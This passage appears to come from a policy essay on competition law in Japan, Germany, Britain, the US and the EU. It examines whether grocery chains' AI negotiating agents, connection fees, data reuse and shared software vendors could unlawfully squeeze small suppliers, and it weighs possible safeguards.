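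Before the revision, the Japan Fair Trade Commission could act against a frozen price only if it was far below the market rate. Now failing to negotiate can itself be a breach. The lawyers 臼杵 and 橋本 (2026) explain in *COMPETITION NEWSLETTER（2026/5）* how the official standards define this breach. The supplier must have had a reason to ask for talks, such as more expensive materials, higher wages, smaller orders or the buyer's own demand for a discount. It can ask in writing or orally. Ignoring the request or repeatedly postponing the talks counts as refusing. A buyer that skips the talks but raises the price by more than the supplier wanted is not in breach.

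The standards do not require a human on the buyer's side. An agent that could adjust its terms, explained the chain's figure and answered the maker's questions could plausibly satisfy them. An agent that replied only that the request was beyond its limit would look much more like a refusal, especially if it could not pass the case to anyone. The firm commitment that makes an agent a strong bargainer would then make its owner liable. 臼杵 and 橋本 advise buyers to keep evidence of the explanations they gave, and a transcript could help either side.

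The connection fee would probably be illegal too, because buyers may not demand unfair economic benefits from these suppliers. Such a demand can be illegal even if the supplier signed a contract agreeing to it. Baker McKenzie's *Japan* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the commission acted against an auto parts company that made a manufacturer store documents and samples for free, although the contract clearly provided for this. Buyers may also no longer deduct bank transfer fees from payments, even if the supplier agreed. The forestry agency's guideline on fair trading, 林野庁's *林業・木材産業における適正取引推進ガイドライン* (2025), has a section on charging suppliers for the use of a system.

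The commission mainly enforces the law by publicly naming the buyer and recommending that it repay its suppliers. These recommendations cost a large company little compared with a European fine, but the commission is issuing many more of them. In the same newsletter, the lawyers 中野 and 小坂 count six in the 2022 fiscal year and 39 in 2025. 臼杵 and 橋本 note that the government budgeted for 59 more staff to work on fair trading. Most of the commission's investigations start from regular surveys of businesses instead of complaints. This largely avoids the problem of suppliers being afraid to complain, because a buyer can't tell which supplier reported it.

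A supplier outside the subcontracting law can rely on Japan's general ban on abusing a superior bargaining position, which covers every kind of trade. In November 2026 the commission warned a chain of 129 home-improvement stores for using suppliers' staff to stock its shelves without paying for their work, as 日本時事新聞's *公取委、ひらせいホームセンターに警告 開店・改装の陳列作業に納入業者の従業員を無償で派遣させる* (2026) reports. A separate food law also asks buyers to make an effort to discuss prices. 日本時事新聞's *農水省、米を調達する19事業者を指導 価格交渉への対応が食料システム法の努力義務違反* (2026) reports that the agriculture ministry gave formal guidance to 19 rice buyers that month. Suppliers had shown them evidence of their costs and asked for talks, but the buyers had either not started any or announced that prices would stay the same. The buyers had admitted this in an official survey, and the ministry did not name them.

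### Dependence in Germany

German competition law applies some of its rules on dominant firms to firms with "relative market power". Under Section 20 of the Act Against Restraints of Competition, a supplier depends on a buyer if it has no sufficient and reasonable alternatives and there is a clear imbalance of power between them. The buyer does not need a large share of the market. The jam maker, with 60 percent of its sales at stake, would have a good argument that it depends on the buyer if it could show that other shops would not take the jam. Since 2021 the rule has protected large firms as well as small ones.

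A buyer with this power may not unfairly obstruct a dependent supplier, treat it worse than similar ones without a good reason, or demand advantages it can't justify. Using an agent for every supplier is probably lawful, since firms may generally organize their own purchasing. The chain would need a reason for the connection fee that the maker could understand, and the amount would have to be proportionate to that reason. If the connection costs the chain €150 per supplier, a fee of €2,000 would be hard to defend. Reusing the maker's data could also count as an unjustified advantage, but that is less certain.

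In the leading case, the supermarket group Edeka demanded better terms from its suppliers in 2009, including back payments, after taking over the discount chain Plus. Germany's Federal Cartel Office found in 2014 that Edeka had broken the law in its dealings with makers of sparkling wine. A court in Düsseldorf overturned the decision, but the Federal Court of Justice largely restored it in 2018. Edeka paid no fine. A supplier facing such demands could have gone out of business long before the final ruling.

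A February 2026 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice may make private claims easier. SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* describes the case, in which a hotel sued the dominant platform Booking.com over several practices, including withholding guests' contact details. The court held that a company seeking to stop such an abuse need not prove that it has already suffered damage, and that seriously offering abusive terms can be enough, even if the dependent company rejects them. A supplier that refused a connection fee could use the same reasoning, though courts may not extend it from dominant firms to those with only relative market power. The court sent the case back to a lower court more than ten years after the hotel filed it.

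The Cartel Office also ordered Amazon to give up €59 million that it had gained by hiding or removing sellers' offers that it considered overpriced. The case relied on a special rule for the largest digital companies, which would not apply to an ordinary supermarket. The government's draft reform of July 2026 deals mainly with mergers and cartels.

### Britain's groceries code

The UK's Groceries Supply Code of Practice has bound the largest grocery retailers since 2010. It now covers 14 named companies, including Tesco, Aldi and Amazon, each with more than £1 billion of UK grocery sales. It protects their direct grocery suppliers of any size. It wouldn't protect the shelving firm, because shelving isn't a grocery.

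The code limits the payments a retailer may demand as a condition of stocking a product, though it doesn't regulate prices or tell retailers how to negotiate. A retailer may demand such payments for promotions, and for new products if the payments reflect its risk. A yearly fee for the agent fits neither exception. The code also bars a retailer from making suppliers buy a service from another company that pays the retailer for the arrangement, unless the supplier's own choice is worse or more expensive. This rule would apply to a chain that took a commission from its software vendor.

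The code also depends on suppliers being able to reach a person. A supplier can ask in writing for a senior buyer, who manages the day-to-day buyers, to review decisions covered by the code. Each retailer must also have a compliance officer. The jam maker could use this route to challenge the fee but probably not the price.

The Groceries Code Adjudicator enforces the code and can fine a retailer up to 1 percent of its UK turnover. Its investigations of Tesco (completed in 2016) and the Co-op (completed in 2019) found breaches but led to no fines. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Amazon had delayed payments to suppliers. Much of the adjudicator's work is informal, and there is some sign that it succeeds. In its yearly survey, the share of suppliers reporting a problem under the code fell from 79 percent in 2014 to about a third a decade later. The survey has no comparison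 group, so other changes in the industry may account for part of that fall.

### Why American law offers less

American competition law protects competition, and courts have mostly judged harm to competition by the effect on consumers. Suppose the chain's agent cuts the price the chain pays for a jar of jam from $2.00 to $1.90, and the chain passes on half of the saving. Shoppers pay five cents less, so the maker will struggle to show harm that a court recognizes.

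The effect on consumers depends on how the buyer gets the lower price. In Inderst's monopsony case, the buyer purchases less, so fewer jars reach the shops and consumers eventually lose too. A buyer that bargains with one supplier at a time can lower the price without buying less, and consumers may gain, at least until suppliers stop investing. Most disputes between a large retailer and a small supplier involve this kind of bargaining. A firm acting alone is generally free to choose its trading partners unless it has or threatens to gain monopoly power, and a chain with 15 percent of grocery sales is far from that.

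American law is much stricter when buyers act together. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), sugar refiners had agreed on the price they would pay beet farmers, and the Supreme Court held that antitrust law protects sellers as well as consumers. Courts can also block mergers that would harm suppliers. In 2022 a judge blocked Penguin Random House from buying the rival publisher Simon & Schuster because authors of likely bestsellers would have received lower advances.

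The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 protects a powerful buyer's rivals rather than its suppliers. It forbids a seller to charge competing buyers different prices for the same goods if that may harm competition. A large buyer also breaks it by knowingly obtaining an illegal discount. If the jam maker gave the chain a discount and refused the same price to a competing corner shop, the maker could be the defendant. It could defend the discount by showing that the chain was cheaper to serve or that it was matching a rival's offer. The act covers goods but not services, so it would not apply to the firm that repairs Walmart's shopping carts.

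The act might still help a supplier in negotiations. A supplier that can credibly tell the agent that the law forbids a special discount has limited its own freedom to concede, as Schelling's buyer did by betting that he would not pay more. But the threat is weak because enforcement is rare. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission sued the drinks distributor Southern Glazer's, its first case under the act in more than 20 years. The commission sued PepsiCo in January 2025 for allegedly favoring one large retailer, and dropped the case in May.

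California went further with AB 325, a law on common pricing algorithms in force since January 2026. It defines these as methods that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. The law bans using one as part of a conspiracy. It also bans using or distributing one while coercing another party to adopt the price or term it recommends, even if there is no conspiracy.

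The jam maker would have to prove that the chain's agent was a common pricing algorithm and that the chain used coercion. An agent that used only the chain's own records would not be a common pricing algorithm, however hard it bargained. The law does not define coercion. Telling a maker that depends on the chain for 60 percent of its sales to accept a price or lose the business might count, but courts may hesitate to call it coercion, because every buyer can walk away from a price. Another law that took effect at the same time raised the maximum criminal fine for companies under California's competition act from $1 million to $6 million.

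### When rival buyers use the same vendor

There is no evidence that Pactum coordinates the offers of the competing grocery chains it works for, but a vendor in its position could do so without the retailers speaking to each other.

Suppose the jam maker has one spare batch, which it would sell for as little as $1.60 a jar. One chain would pay up to $2.40 and another up to $2.20. If they compete, the first must offer about $2.20 to win the batch. If one vendor runs both agents and lets neither go above $1.80, the maker loses 40 cents a jar. The vendor does much less harm here if it only learns that the maker would accept $1.60, because the chains would still bid against each other, but that knowledge hurts a supplier with only one likely customer.

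Courts do not treat shared software as illegal in itself. In August 2025 an American appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs did not argue on appeal that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, did involve such data. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents, and would let it train its models only on data at least a year old. A similar rule for vendors of negotiating agents would let them learn how suppliers bargain in general while keeping each supplier's recent concessions confidential.

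In Europe, staying silent can be enough to implicate a buyer in collusion. In the *Eturas* case, the administrator of a Lithuanian booking system used the system to tell travel agencies that it was capping their online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it. A retailer therefore has good reason to object in writing if its vendor advertises that it keeps prices in line across its clients.

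The US Federal Trade Commission could not judge Covisint's effects while the exchange had no operating rules. To judge a vendor of negotiating software, a regulator would need more than the operating rules. The risk lies in how the software uses each client's records, so the regulator would have to inspect that directly.

### Safeguards and their costs

Buyers object, with good reason, that they will use fewer small suppliers if further protection makes them more expensive to deal with. Suppose the chain earns €300 a year more from this jam than it would from the next-best brand. It would keep the maker under a rule that costs it €50 a year per supplier, but drop the maker under one that costs €400. Rules that cost money only when somebody uses them are therefore safer than rules that add a fixed cost for every supplier.

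EU legislators had a similar concern, that protecting only some suppliers could divert trade to unprotected ones. The food directive's preamble gives this as one reason for covering fairly large firms and suppliers outside the EU. The British code goes further by protecting direct suppliers of every size, so a retailer can't escape its rules by replacing a small jam maker with a large one.

**A human contact.** The nearest existing model is the senior buyer in the British code. If a chain has 5,000 suppliers and one in ten asks for a person twice a year, at an hour each and €50 an hour, the requests cost €50,000 a year. That is €10 per supplier, too little to make the chain drop anyone. Some suppliers may ask for a person only to escape the agent's limits, which would weaken the chain's commitment to those limits. A rule could allow for this by guaranteeing human review of errors, rising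 costs and threats to end the relationship, and leaving ordinary haggling to the agent. The EU's AI Act requires only that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, which would at least help the truck dispatchers who don't realize they are.

**The supplier's own agent.** The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argued in a 2025 position paper for agents that users control, as an alternative to agents run by the large platforms. A supplier with such an agent could negotiate at any hour and keep its own records. Buyers can reasonably object that unknown software might overload their systems or accept orders without authority. Checking each supplier's identity once, as Cofinity-X does, addresses much of this concern at little cost. But a supplier with the right to use its own agent may still have a weak one, and in the bargaining experiments weak agents sometimes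 sold at a loss.

**Cost sharing.** Iacovou and colleagues recommended subsidies for small firms joining EDI, and Germany's government now pays some of the cost of joining Catena-X. A buyer that had to pay the whole cost might leave small suppliers out or recover the money by paying them less. Neither is likely if the connection is cheap, and a buyer that pays has a reason to keep it cheap. Sam's Club, for example, found a much cheaper way to tag pallets once it was doing the work itself. For an agent that works in a web browser, a ban on fees should cost buyers very little. The ban would matter more if a buyer wanted every supplier to rebuild its catalog.

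**Limits on data use.** The European Commission recommends model contract terms for data sharing, but firms don't have to use them. A strict limit could stop the agent from finding trades that suit both sides. A narrower rule would let the chain use the data for the contract under discussion, but forbid it to pass them to other buyers or use them to launch a competing jam. The chain would lose little that it needs for buying jam, so it would have little reason to drop the maker. The rule would be hard to enforce, since only an audit could show what the software had done with the data.

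**Open interfaces.** Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar also call for open standards that let agents from different companies work together, and software companies have already built some. A common format for quotations would cost buyers something at first, but suppliers would no longer need a new connection for each customer. Large buyers may resist a common format because it would make it easier for suppliers to leave. It would also make suppliers easier to compare and replace, which would hurt a jam maker that competes only on price.

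FoodDrinkEurope's *Unfair trading practices* (2026) argues that current EU rules no longer capture how retailers behave, so the directive's revision is an obvious place to propose such safeguards. The existing directive could also provide evidence on whether buyers drop small suppliers that are protected. A buyer with €30 million in turnover must follow the directive when it buys from a supplier with €9.9 million but not from one with €10.1 million. If protection drives buyers away, buyers of that size should have shifted orders toward suppliers just above €10 million since countries began applying the rules in 2021.
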